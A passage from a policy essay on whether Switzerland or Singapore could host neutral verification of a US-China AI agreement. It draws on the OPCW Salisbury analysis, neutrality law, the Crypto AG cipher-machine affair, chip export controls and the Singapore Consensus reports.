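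No government could block the analysis, because Britain had invited the inspectors and, as the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018) states, no member state took part in the technical work. Russia challenged the result instead. On 14 April its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly named Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland as one of the four. He accepted that the samples contained the nerve agent A-234 but said that Spiez had also found BZ, an incapacitating drug he associated with NATO countries.

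Four days later the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained that the laboratories had found a precursor of BZ because his staff had put it in a control sample. The laboratories had reported it correctly and so passed the check. Spiez could not defend itself because its contract forbade it even to confirm that it had taken part. The day after Üzümcü spoke, The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia's foreign ministry was still sceptical of the investigation.

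Spiez was also a target for spies, and secrecy about who did the work did not protect it for long. In October 2018 the Dutch government disclosed that it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW. They had allegedly planned to travel on to Spiez, according to DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands*. The laboratory confirmed that there had been attempts to hack it, SecurityWeek reported, and the Swiss foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador. The attackers may have wanted to learn what the laboratories had found, or to discredit their findings.

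The accused government never accepted the result, but other governments could rely on it because several laboratories had reached it separately. That is quite useful if their support matters. Under an agreement between only the United States and China, there would be fewer governments to persuade, and the accused would be Beijing or Washington.

Inspectors checking AI compliance could copy parts of the method. They could choose chips or network taps at random from a shipment and send them to laboratories in several countries, which would take them apart to look for hidden changes. They could add devices with known flaws as controls. Before the tests, the attestor could give both governments a cryptographic commitment to the list of controls. If an official from either government later presented a planted flaw as a real one, the attestor would reveal the list, and anyone could check it against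 the commitment.

A finished model is a worse candidate, because sending its weights to four laboratories would create four places to steal them from.

### What could justify a third country for AI?

Leklem and Maheshwari identify three ways in which AI differs from weapons, and two of them add little to the case for a neutral host. One is that skilled inspectors would be expensive. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A small country would have the same problem and fewer engineers to hire. The other is that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the OPCW's 1997 rules largely still hold. Somebody would have to keep revising the procedures, but a joint commission like the INF Treaty's could do that.

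Their third point is that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector may have to judge whether a model is dangerous. An inspector from the rival country would have an interest in the answer, so the third-country arbitrators in The Hague are a better precedent here than the officers at Votkinsk.

A more basic difference is that an inspector who handled a model's weights or secret safety tests might leave with a usable copy. Looking into a canister at Votkinsk did not give an American inspector a missile, so the INF negotiators did not have this reason to move inspections to a third country.

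That reason applies only to checks that expose the weights or the tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared training, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. A rival government could therefore run this check itself.

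The United States and the Soviet Union also had comparable arsenals to open to each other, whereas the United States has far more AI computing power than China. Miars and colleagues think strict verification depends on political symmetry, and they expect AI oversight to remain selective, with more reporting and less access to systems and training data. If they are right, Washington and Beijing may never agree to the deep checks where a neutral host would be most useful.

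Third countries may find it easier to gain a role in disputes. Chennery and colleagues found that organisations carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, which are inspections of a suspected violation, although they supplied only 21% of all the mechanisms. The sample is small, and most of the organisations served multilateral treaties, so the pattern may reflect the type of treaty. It is at least consistent with rivals doing the routine checks themselves and calling in an outsider when one accuses the other.

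A challenge inspection still requires someone to make an accusation, and Leklem and Maheshwari note that governments have tended not to request one when the suspect has a great power behind it. In a deal between Washington and Beijing, the suspect would itself be a great power, and a small host would be reluctant to offend either government. Leklem and Maheshwari propose that anomalies in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. The two governments could set the threshold in the agreement, so the host's officials would be following terms both had signed.

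## How neutral is Switzerland, and what could it offer?

A host needs both rivals to accept it, even if its officials only carry out agreed terms. Switzerland has an advantage because American and Chinese delegations have negotiated in Geneva and dozens of international bodies have their legal seat there. Its main weakness is its record on protecting secrets. For decades, a Swiss company sold foreign governments cipher machines that American and German intelligence agencies had rigged, and Swiss intelligence officers knew about the rigging from 1993.

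### Two rounds of talks and a summit

The United States and China held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the Chinese participants, who came from four ministries and agencies, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Americans complained about China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Each side published its own summary.

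*China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), published by China's State Council, described the Geneva talks as the start of a series, but the Biden administration never held a second meeting. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). The two delegations had arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they might achieve. Better preparation by the two governments might have prevented this, but the choice of venue could not have.

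The trade talks a year later went better. On 12 May 2025 the two governments agreed to suspend most of the tariffs they had just imposed on each other (White House, *Joint Statement Between the United States and China on Trade Negotiations*, 2025). China's lead negotiator thanked the Swiss government for its support and hospitality (Geopolitechs, *Full transcript of China's press conference*). The talks then moved to London in June and Stockholm in July (White House, *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm*, 2025).

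Britain and Sweden both belong to NATO, the American-led military alliance. If China is willing to negotiate there, its willingness to meet in Geneva is weak evidence that it would let Swiss officials guard a Chinese model. The United States and China have both agreed to meet in Switzerland for a few days at a time, but no one has publicly asked either government to agree to more.

Switzerland's next large AI meeting is the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, the fifth in a series of international summits on AI governance. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of preparing it. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has experience managing a scientific site that many governments share.

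The main event of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit will cost about 6 million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In January, the Swiss Federal Council (2026) had announced that the existing budget would cover the costs, with contributions from third parties. Sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results, which is sensible because the most likely sponsors include companies that an AI agreement would regulate.

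The summit has two priorities, AI as a source of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use of AI. Verification could fit under the second, but neither the government's announcement nor the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentions it. The Office says the framework can accommodate new developments, and it invites governments, companies and researchers to hold preparatory events. A small trial of Amodo's and Lucid Computing's equipment would be a good preparatory event, and it would show whether American and Chinese engineers would attend.

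### What the law of neutrality covers

The duties of a neutral state come mainly from the Hague Conventions of 1907. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Neutrality* (2026), Switzerland must stay out of wars between other states, give the warring parties no military support, and keep them from using its territory. If it restricts private exports of military equipment, it must treat both sides alike. In return, other states must respect its territory.

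These rules apply only to wars between states. Anything else a government does voluntarily so that other states will believe in its neutrality is what the Swiss call neutrality policy. The constitution requires the government and parliament to safeguard neutrality, but treats it as a means of protecting the country and does not list it among the country's purposes. Hosting an attestor in peacetime would therefore be a policy choice that the law of neutrality neither requires nor forbids.

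If the United States and China went to war, a Swiss site that only compared commitments might survive, because it would serve both sides equally. But if one side was training military models there, Switzerland would probably have to stop the work, because it is not allowed to let a warring party use its territory. The chips that Harack and colleagues propose pooling as a guarantee could therefore become unusable in the kind of crisis the guarantee was meant for.

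Switzerland has applied the law of neutrality against the United States. The Swiss government classed the 2003 US invasion of Iraq as a war between states because the UN Security Council had not explicitly authorised it, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Neutrality Under Scrutiny in the Iraq Conflict* explains. The government closed Swiss airspace to American military flights connected with the war.

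Switzerland's response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was more disputed. After a brief hesitation, and under foreign pressure, the government adopted most of the European Union's sanctions against Russia. The legal argument concerns Articles 7 and 9 of the 1907 convention on land warfare. Under Article 7, a neutral state need not stop exports of anything an army could use. Under Article 9, any restrictions it does place on those exports must apply to both sides. According to an article published by E-International Relations, a trade embargo on Russia alone contradicts this rule.

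The Swiss government responds that sanctions enforce international law and are not a way of taking part in a war. Swissinfo's *Do sanctions undermine Swiss neutrality?* presents this view and the opposing one, and calls the question complex and highly political. An expert interviewed in Corriere del Ticino's *Switzerland and sanctions* warns against confusing neutrality law with sanctions that Switzerland has adopted from other states. Swissinfo reports that some international lawyers go further and argue that the UN Charter overrides equal treatment of the warring parties when one is the aggressor.

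Switzerland treated both sides equally on weapons and refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. This annoyed Ukraine's supporters, while Russia decided that Switzerland's sanctions had ended Swiss neutrality and would not let it represent Ukraine in Moscow.

Chinese officials would probably ask what Bern would do if the European Union imposed similar sanctions on China, for example after an attack on Taiwan. They may be a little reassured that Switzerland has not adopted the EU's 2021 sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, has said the government will keep deciding on sanctions case by case, so nobody can promise Beijing an answer in advance.

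### Two readings of the September vote

On 27 September 2026, the Swiss voted on a proposal to write a stricter form of neutrality into the constitution. The right-wing Swiss People's Party led the campaign for it. The proposal would have made neutrality "perpetual and armed", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. It would have barred Switzerland from cooperating with a military alliance unless the country was under attack or about to be. It would also have barred sanctions on countries at war, except UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions, and required Switzerland to use its neutrality to mediate.

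Every canton rejected the proposal, and so did 70.15% of voters.

The government regards the result as support for its existing policy. "This result is not a vote against neutrality," Cassis said. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* similarly concludes that voters accept neutrality as a tool that the government can adapt to events. It also attributes the defeat partly to doubts about the sponsors' motives, so some voters may have been rejecting the party more than its text. On this reading, Swiss policy since 2022 has a large majority behind it, and foreign governments can expect it to survive the next election.

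The other reading starts from the supporters' complaint, reported in Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026), that the country had moved too close to the EU and NATO. If they are right, voters approved that move when they declined, by more than two to one, to limit their government's discretion. A rival that fears Swiss alignment with the West can point out that only the judgement of seven ministers prevents it.

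China has not said publicly which reading of Swiss neutrality it prefers. *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted Cassis and several Swiss newspapers that approved of the result, and added no criticism. Although a news report is not official policy, this is a faint sign that Beijing does not want a quarrel over the vote.

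A host would have to answer the second reading, because Beijing's consent depends on what it fears Bern might do. But the rejected text would not have helped much, because it covered alliances and sanctions on countries at war, not spying or export controls. Judging by its summary, the proposal would not have stopped Swiss intelligence from working with the CIA. A treaty written for the site would protect both rivals better than any general definition of neutrality.

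A treaty to host inspectors might go to a vote, because Swiss citizens can demand a referendum on many treaties by collecting 50,000 signatures. A referendum would add months, and voters might reject the treaty. But if they approved it, Switzerland would be much harder to turn against the inspectors than South Korea was in 1954.

### What Washington can do to the Swiss economy

On 7 August 2025, less than three months after the trade talks in Geneva, a 39% US tariff on Swiss goods took effect, a higher rate than the United States charged any other rich country. President Trump's complaint was the American trade deficit with Switzerland, and the dispute had nothing to do with neutrality. Hosting the talks did not protect the Swiss from the tariff.

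A group of Swiss business leaders visited Trump in the Oval Office and brought a gold bar and a Rolex desk clock. The two governments settled ten days later, in mid-November. Washington cut its tariff on Swiss goods to 15%, the same as for the EU. Switzerland lowered its duties on American industrial products and allowed fixed amounts of American beef, bison and poultry in duty-free. Swiss companies were to invest $200 billion in the United States by the end of 2028.

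The episode lasted about three months, and it shows how quickly Washington can put economic pressure on Switzerland and how willing the Swiss are to settle. It doesn't show that they would break a promise to a third party, since the Americans wanted only money and market access. But Chinese officials would notice that Swiss companies negotiated alongside the government, and they might worry that a watchmaker facing a 39% tariff would press ministers to make concessions over a verification facility.

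Switzerland also has military ties to the West. It has taken part in NATO's Partnership for Peace since 1996. It has ordered American F-35 fighters and Patriot air defence missiles, and in 2025 the United States postponed the Patriot deliveries to supply Ukraine first. The aircraft will need American spare parts and software for as long as they fly. The EU surrounds the country and buys roughly half its exports.

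China also has some influence over Switzerland. The two countries have had a free trade agreement in force since 2014 and began negotiating an update in 2024. Losing the Chinese market would hurt Swiss makers of watches, medicines and machines. But China has no equivalent of the F-35 contract, and it would reasonably expect most of the pressure on a Swiss host to come from the United States.

The United States does not treat Switzerland as a full ally. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that gave 18 partner countries almost free access to advanced AI chips. Switzerland was not among them and would have faced a cap, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect. The episode suggests that Switzerland could not assume it would get export licences for a verification site.

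### Engineers, machines and immunities

Switzerland has more relevant skill than most countries its size. In September 2024, the national supercomputing centre in Lugano opened Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips designed for AI. Researchers at the two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, used it to train a language model, Apertus, which they released in September 2025 with its training data and methods. Inspectors who have run a large training job from start to finish, as these researchers have, are more likely to spot false training records.

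Inspectors could use the Swiss supercomputer Alps to recompute samples of a frontier training run. Alps is too small to repeat a whole run, since the largest American AI sites have hundreds of thousands of chips, but inspectors would not need it to. A more awkward problem is that Alps uses Nvidia chips, so it could not serve as the third set of computers in Cankaya's audit room.

Hiring would also be difficult because Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Huawei all have offices in Zurich. These employers give the city its pool of specialists, but they pay far more than a public inspectorate could. Many good candidates would have worked for a company they were about to inspect, more often an American one than a Chinese one.

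Switzerland's best offer is a legal seat. The Host State Act, in force since 2008, lets the government grant privileges and immunities to international organisations. It also covers less conventional bodies, which matters because an attestor might need AI companies on its board. Global health funds such as Gavi, whose board includes governments, companies and charities, already have this status in Geneva. Swiss officials have negotiated dozens of agreements granting such status and could draw on them for an AI attestor.

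Two UN bodies with some expertise in the subject, the International Telecommunication Union and the disarmament research institute UNIDIR, are also in Geneva. David Edelman, a former White House official who spoke at a UNIDIR conference in June 2026, told the Brookings podcast that people in the corridors were asking for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He doubted that international organisations could keep up with the technology, since governments themselves were struggling to. The Swiss government has approved 269 million francs, about 45 times the budget of the summit, to strengthen Geneva as a centre of international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025).

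Immunities keep out the host country's police and courts, which act openly and with a warrant, but they offer much less protection against its intelligence service, which would act in secret.

### The cipher machines from Zug

The inventor Boris Hagelin set up Crypto AG in the Swiss canton of Zug in 1952. The company made machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. Hagelin had already agreed with American codebreakers to sell his best models only to countries they approved. According to Rodriguez's *Operation RUBICON*, American agencies designed the inner workings of the machines after 1967, and in 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company.

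From then on, Crypto AG made at least two versions of each product. NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy the secure version, although the owners removed some allies from that list over time. Other customers got a version whose messages the Americans could break within seconds. At its height, the company sold to more than 120 governments. By one estimate, American codebreakers could read 96% of the messages they intercepted from the rigged machines.

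Egypt used Crypto AG's machines, so when the United States mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, it was reading Egypt's messages to its Arab allies. A CIA history of the operation called this access "priceless".

Iran suspected Crypto AG's machines, and in March 1992 it arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in Tehran. Bühler knew nothing about the company's owners. He spent nine months in prison, until the company paid $1 million in bail that the BND had secretly provided. The BND sold its share soon afterwards. The CIA kept the company until 2018, and journalists who had obtained the CIA's history of the operation published the story in February 2020.

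### What the Swiss authorities knew

The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that supervises the intelligence services, then opened an inquiry. It questioned 32 current and former officials, including three former ministers, and published its findings that November as *Fall Crypto AG* (2020).

By autumn 1993, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service, then part of the army, knew that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak encryption machines. It let this continue and collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too. After the service became a civilian office in 2001, it obtained this information with the Americans' agreement. The GPDel therefore considers this cooperation between the two services and concludes that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

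The service hid what it knew from the rest of the state. When Bühler's arrest led the federal police to investigate the company in 1994, the service told them it had no indication that foreign agencies were behind the company. The police never established who the owners were. No defence minister learned of the operation until 2019. The GPDel asked about the police investigation in 1994 and examined Swiss cryptology in 2007 and 2009, but nobody told it about the operation either. In 2017 the head of the service was offered clear evidence and declined to accept it in writing. Between 2011 and 2014 the service also destroyed correspondence with foreign partners that it should have kept.

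The GPDel found cases in which the decrypted messages had also greatly helped the Swiss authorities and army. A committee member cited the dispute with Libya over Swiss hostages as one example, according to Swissinfo.

The inquiry found the cooperation lawful, but the GPDel objected that intelligence officers had made a political decision that belonged to ministers. The Swiss government also denies any breach of neutrality law. It argues that Article 9 does not apply because the case did not involve restrictions that the state had placed on warring parties. Rodriguez, a lawyer at the Swiss foreign ministry writing in a personal capacity, thinks a breach unlikely but finds two possible exceptions. Switzerland would have broken its duties if Crypto AG supplied or serviced rigged machines for Yugoslavia around the Kosovo war of 1999, or for Iraq around the invasion of 2003. Both countries had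 been customers. In the Iraqi case, Switzerland would have been helping the Americans to read Iraqi messages while closing its airspace to them.

### Why the case counts against a Swiss attestor

An attestor would supply devices and assurances to governments that cannot fully check them, as Crypto AG did. The company's customers relied partly on Switzerland's reputation. Its own salesman believed the rigged machines were sound, and an honest Swiss inspector could likewise vouch for a rigged network tap without knowing it.

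If the Swiss defence minister had assured Iran in 2005 that no foreign service was using a Swiss firm to spy on it, he would have been wrong without knowing it. A headquarters agreement carries the same risk, because the ministers who make it may also be unaware of such spying.

Beijing has more reason to worry than Washington, because the foreign partner was the CIA. Swiss law still lets the intelligence service use a Swiss company together with a foreign service to collect information about other countries, and the foreign service's activity is then not a crime in Switzerland. The GPDel adds that Swiss law does not provide for treating all foreign states equally in intelligence matters. The government decides which foreign services it is politically opportune to work with. A country can therefore be neutral in every war and still take sides in espionage, which is the threat a neutral data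 centre has to withstand.

The damage is arguably smaller than it looks. The Swiss government has said that the affair did not harm the country's credibility and that other states hardly reacted. China is not among the 62 customers that Rodriguez could identify, though these are only about half of the total. Iran is among them and had jailed Bühler, yet it still accepted the Swiss as messengers during the 2026 war.

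The Iranian example is weaker than it seems, since a protecting power carries messages that the Americans are supposed to read, and a leak to the CIA would do Iran little harm. Governments that had bought the machines also had reason to keep quiet, because a protest would have confirmed how much the Americans had read. A better argument in Switzerland's favour is that its parliament investigated and published the results, which few countries do for their spies, although it did so only after the CIA's own history had leaked.

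### What could repair the record

*Fall Crypto AG* (2021) is the Swiss Federal Council's reply to the GPDel. The Council agreed that the intelligence service should have informed ministers. It planned to set criteria for which operations must come before it, and wanted these to cover any operation of political weight, whether or not a Swiss company was involved. It rejected a recommendation to give the defence minister new means of getting information because the rules already required the service to report every operation to the minister once a year, though officers had left out the Crypto AG operation.

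That diagnosis implies that more reporting rules would not have prevented the affair. The government also accepted a recommendation to keep Swiss codebreaking skills current, partly through exchanges with foreign services. The GPDel believes that the ability to check equipment for flaws cannot be separated from these skills. The experts best qualified to check an attestor's devices for backdoors may therefore work with people who would want to install backdoors.

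A host agreement could go further than the 2021 reply. The Swiss parliament could forbid the intelligence service to use the attestor, its staff, its suppliers or its building to collect information, either alone or with a partner. It could make any such operation a crime even when the Swiss service took part, which would close the exemption in the present law. The agreement could also require every supplier to prove who ultimately owns it. Crypto AG's owners stayed hidden from the police for decades, so an entry in a company register would not be enough.

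In its reply, the government also warns that a Swiss supplier with branches abroad may be legally obliged to help the authorities in those countries, and it gives the United States and China as examples. This would rule out most large consulting and auditing firms, which have offices in both.

A determined intelligence service could break all these rules in secret, as has happened before, so the site's design has to limit what a breach could achieve. The Crypto AG affair suggests how. As far as the GPDel could establish, the company never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could examine the equipment and even influence its design. Another Swiss firm did sell the authorities insecure devices, but they found and fixed the faults. The buyers who suffered were those who had to take the equipment's security on trust.

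Washington and Beijing would both have to be in the position of the Swiss authorities, each with the full design of every device, the right to pick units at random and take them apart, and its own experts to do so. Cankaya's network tap partly meets this need, because the Prover can check what the tap sends. Under such a design, a Swiss agent who corrupted one device would run a serious risk of being caught by a government with strong reason to publicise it.

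Switzerland could also host the attestor without supplying any of its equipment. The attestor could have its seat, immunities and hearings in Geneva, buy its devices from several other countries, and never store a model's weights or a secret test on Swiss soil. Its files would still include lists of chips and records of disputes that an intelligence service would like to read, but a leak of those would do much less damage than a leak of weights or tests.

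## How neutral is Singapore, and what could it offer?

Singapore has never claimed legal neutrality like Switzerland's. Its ministers say it acts on principle and does not choose sides between the United States and China. These principles include respect for borders, treaties and open sea lanes, which a small trading city depends on. Mothership (2025) reported that Chan Chun Sing, the defence minister, told an audience in China that big and small countries share a responsibility to uphold international law, and that Singapore was not a mouthpiece.

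A state that acts on principle will sometimes take a position on other countries' wars, and the side it opposes is unlikely to see it as neutral. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Singapore banned exports of weapons and some electronics to Russia, cut off four Russian banks and barred its financial firms from helping the Russian state raise money. Singapore had seldom imposed sanctions without a UN Security Council decision, and no other Southeast Asian government joined it. Within days, Russia put Singapore on its list of unfriendly countries, alongside Switzerland.

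Singapore and Switzerland, the two best-known candidates, have therefore taken similar positions despite their different doctrines. Chinese officials would have to ask both countries what they would do after an attack on Taiwan. Singapore's answer matters more because American warships use its ports.

### Friends with both

Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States, but a 1990 memorandum, renewed in 2019 until 2035, lets American ships and aircraft use its bases. Changi naval base can berth an aircraft carrier, and the US Navy runs its regional logistics from the island. Singapore's pilots train in the United States, and it has ordered F-35 fighters, so like Switzerland it will depend on American parts and software. It has also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative.

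China has been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013, and the two countries began negotiating an upgrade of their free trade agreement in November 2026. Their navies also exercise together. In 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that a Singaporean frigate had arrived in Zhanjiang, in southern China, for drills. Singapore's military ties with China are much shallower than its ties with the United States, and a Chinese officer assessing Singapore as a host would not treat the two as equivalent.

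Singapore's access to both governments is still unusual. On 17 November 2026 Josephine Teo, its digital minister, discussed chip rules with the American official in charge of export controls. Three days later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the day after that he discussed international coordination on AI safety with Premier Li Qiang in Beijing. Yew (2026) reports in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* that Wong wants American and Chinese technologies to be tested and used side by side. His example was self-driving cars. Two Chinese companies already run trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028.

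Wong also conceded that some split may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas. Frontier models and the chips that train them are among the most sensitive technologies, so his hopes for robotaxis are weak evidence that either power would let Singapore hold a model's weights.

### Nine armoured vehicles in Hong Kong

Singapore is short of land, and its army has trained in Taiwan since the 1970s. In November 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine of its Terrex troop carriers, which were returning from an exercise in Taiwan on a commercial container ship. China's foreign ministry protested to Singapore about its military contacts with Taiwan. Singapore replied that the vehicles were government property and that no other state could lawfully detain them. Hong Kong returned them at the end of January 2017.

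Hong Kong's customs service said that the shipping company lacked the right permit, and it later prosecuted the company and the ship's captain. Nobody has shown publicly that Beijing ordered the seizure. But relations were already poor because Singapore had spoken up for an international tribunal's ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea that July. Beijing used the incident to press its point about Taiwan. Singapore got its vehicles back and kept training in Taiwan. The episode is fairly encouraging evidence of how Singapore might act as a host under pressure, although it involved nine vehicles rather than a rival's AI secrets.

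A headquarters agreement with Singapore would bind only Singapore, but equipment shipped to a site there would sometimes pass through ports that China or an American ally controls. Customs officers at those ports could legally open a crate of network taps. The United States and China would do better to fly sensitive devices directly, with an escort from each side, and to treat any device that had been out of their sight as compromised.

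### What the scientists agreed

Singapore's main contribution to AI safety so far is a pair of reports by scientists. More than 100 people from 11 countries met there on 26 April 2025, and in May the organisers published the result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025). It sorts technical research into three areas: assessing an AI system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them once they are in use. It does not cover policy.

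The American contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but not from the big Chinese technology companies. All took part as individuals, so the report does not bind any company or government.

Song and colleagues argue for working together because some safety research gives a competitor very little advantage. Boeing and Airbus share information about accidents because a crash hurts both. The same, they think, could hold for thresholds of unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents and some verification mechanisms. They add that a developer might usefully warn others that a new system could help criminals, but that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive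 to share.

In the Consensus, "verification" usually means checking that an AI system does what its designers specified, which is an engineering question rather than a diplomatic one. Two short passages come closer to an attestor's work. The first describes an ideal for outside testing in which the evaluator cannot access the model's parameters and the developer cannot learn which tests the evaluator ran. The imaginary developer in Hangzhou and its American testers would both want this. In the second, the Consensus says that mechanisms built into chips could help to verify compliance with international agreements, if engineers can make them work.

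A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) goes further on hardware. It calls hardware mechanisms an area of mutual interest because they could let governments verify commitments across borders without exposing trade secrets. That claim is conditional on "given trusted hardware", a problem nobody has solved. The paper also cites Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues, whose proposals a neutral host would be carrying out. The Consensus therefore shows that Chinese and American researchers find the idea worth pursuing, but it adds no new evidence that the idea works.

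Bengio and colleagues also report that developers now use their most capable models internally before releasing them, often without outside oversight, and describe this as a potential barrier to international agreements. A host could not fix this problem, and an attestor in Singapore that tested only the models its parties submitted would miss those systems.

The list of contributors changed between the two meetings, and the 2026 list includes Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions. Neither edition lists anyone from a US federal agency, although Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU sent officials to both meetings. Singapore can clearly bring American and Chinese scientists together, but it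 has had less success with the US government, whose consent a verification site would need.

### Testing with one group, comparing notes with the other

In 2024 Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute. That November the institute joined its American and British counterparts in testing Meta's Llama 3.1 for the launch of an international network of such institutes. In 2025 it helped run larger joint exercises, one on how models behave in different languages and another on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In the agent exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

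Joint testing is useful practice for an attestor because institutes in different countries have to agree on a test, run it separately and explain any differences. But Meta had already published Llama's weights, so there was no need to protect them from the testers, as there would be with an unreleased model. China is also not a member of the network.

Singapore also deals with China on AI through the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which supplies much of the secretariat for the Consensus. IMDA and CAICT have compared their AI governance frameworks point by point so that companies operating in both countries don't have to repeat compliance work. IMDA also has an agreement on digital matters with Chongqing and China's National Data Administration, one of 27 agreements that Singapore's Prime Minister's Office listed after a meeting of the two governments. Yew reports that Singapore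 has also mapped its testing framework, AI Verify, against the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework.

If Washington and Beijing ever had to agree on what a safety test should contain, Singaporean officials who had already translated each side's rules for the other would save them time. That service would be modest and would not expose anyone's secrets. Singapore does not appear to have offered to host anything more ambitious, such as an attestor or a neutral data centre.

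### Whose "trusted" data centre?

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. Prosecutors allege the men lied to the suppliers about who would end up using the servers. The servers had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips that American rules keep from China.

The men were not charged with breaking those American rules, because Singapore does not enforce them. Its strategic goods law follows controls agreed by many countries, such as those of the UN Security Council, and a minister told parliament in 2025 that the American chip rules are unilateral and fall outside it, according to iTiger's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026) repeated this position in April 2026, after an American indictment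 over chips diverted to China. Singapore will investigate only breaches of its own laws, though it does not condone companies that use their Singapore links to get around other countries' controls.

This is a respectable position for a neutral host, since Singapore refuses to police for either power. It also means that the rules of an AI agreement would have no force in Singapore until its parliament wrote them into domestic law, for example by making it a crime to tamper with an attestor's equipment or give the attestor false records. The governing party has held power since 1959 and has a large majority, so it could pass such a law quickly, though a later government could repeal it just as quickly.

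In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department placed Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk of chips reaching China. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, or to any data centre in the world that provides heavy computing to companies based in China. American agencies are investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

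Wong responded that his government could facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use their chips. Strictly, this is consistent with the April statement, because letting American officials check does not require Singapore to enforce American law. But Singapore made the offer under pressure and only to the United States. These checks are the closest thing to verification that Singapore has publicly offered to support, and their purpose is to find out whether Chinese companies are using the chips.

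Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised this cooperation on 1 December. "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," he said. He added that a chip's location is only half the question, because somebody on the other side of the world may be using it. An attestor would face the same problem, so methods that Singapore developed to address this could later be useful for verification. But an American official's idea of a trusted data centre is one that Chinese users cannot reach. A neutral data centre would have to run Chinese models, and its American chips could need a licence because of both their location and their users.

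### The company that moved

Chinese entrepreneurs have used Singapore to put some distance between themselves and Beijing. In a Reuters report of 24 April 2026, Potkin, Kok and Fu described it as neutral ground for AI companies, where Chinese-founded start-ups hoped to operate beyond government reach and American ones could hire foreigners without strict visa rules. Founders told customers that intellectual property held there was outside Chinese and American government controls. The reporters wrote that Singapore was becoming more a place to keep both powers at a distance than a link between them.

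Three days later, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to reverse its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents. Manus had moved from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, reportedly with Beijing's approval, just after the US Treasury questioned an American fund's $75 million investment in it. Less than six months after the move, Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta, and China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January.

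Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*, describes Singapore's position with the phrase "Neutrality is not insulation." In Kam's account, the order treated Manus as a Chinese capability about to pass into an American platform, wherever the company was registered. Beijing probably cared more about where the early research had taken place, who would control the core technology after the sale, and what the engineers knew. It probably also feared that a new owner and address could make a product's Chinese origins harder to see.

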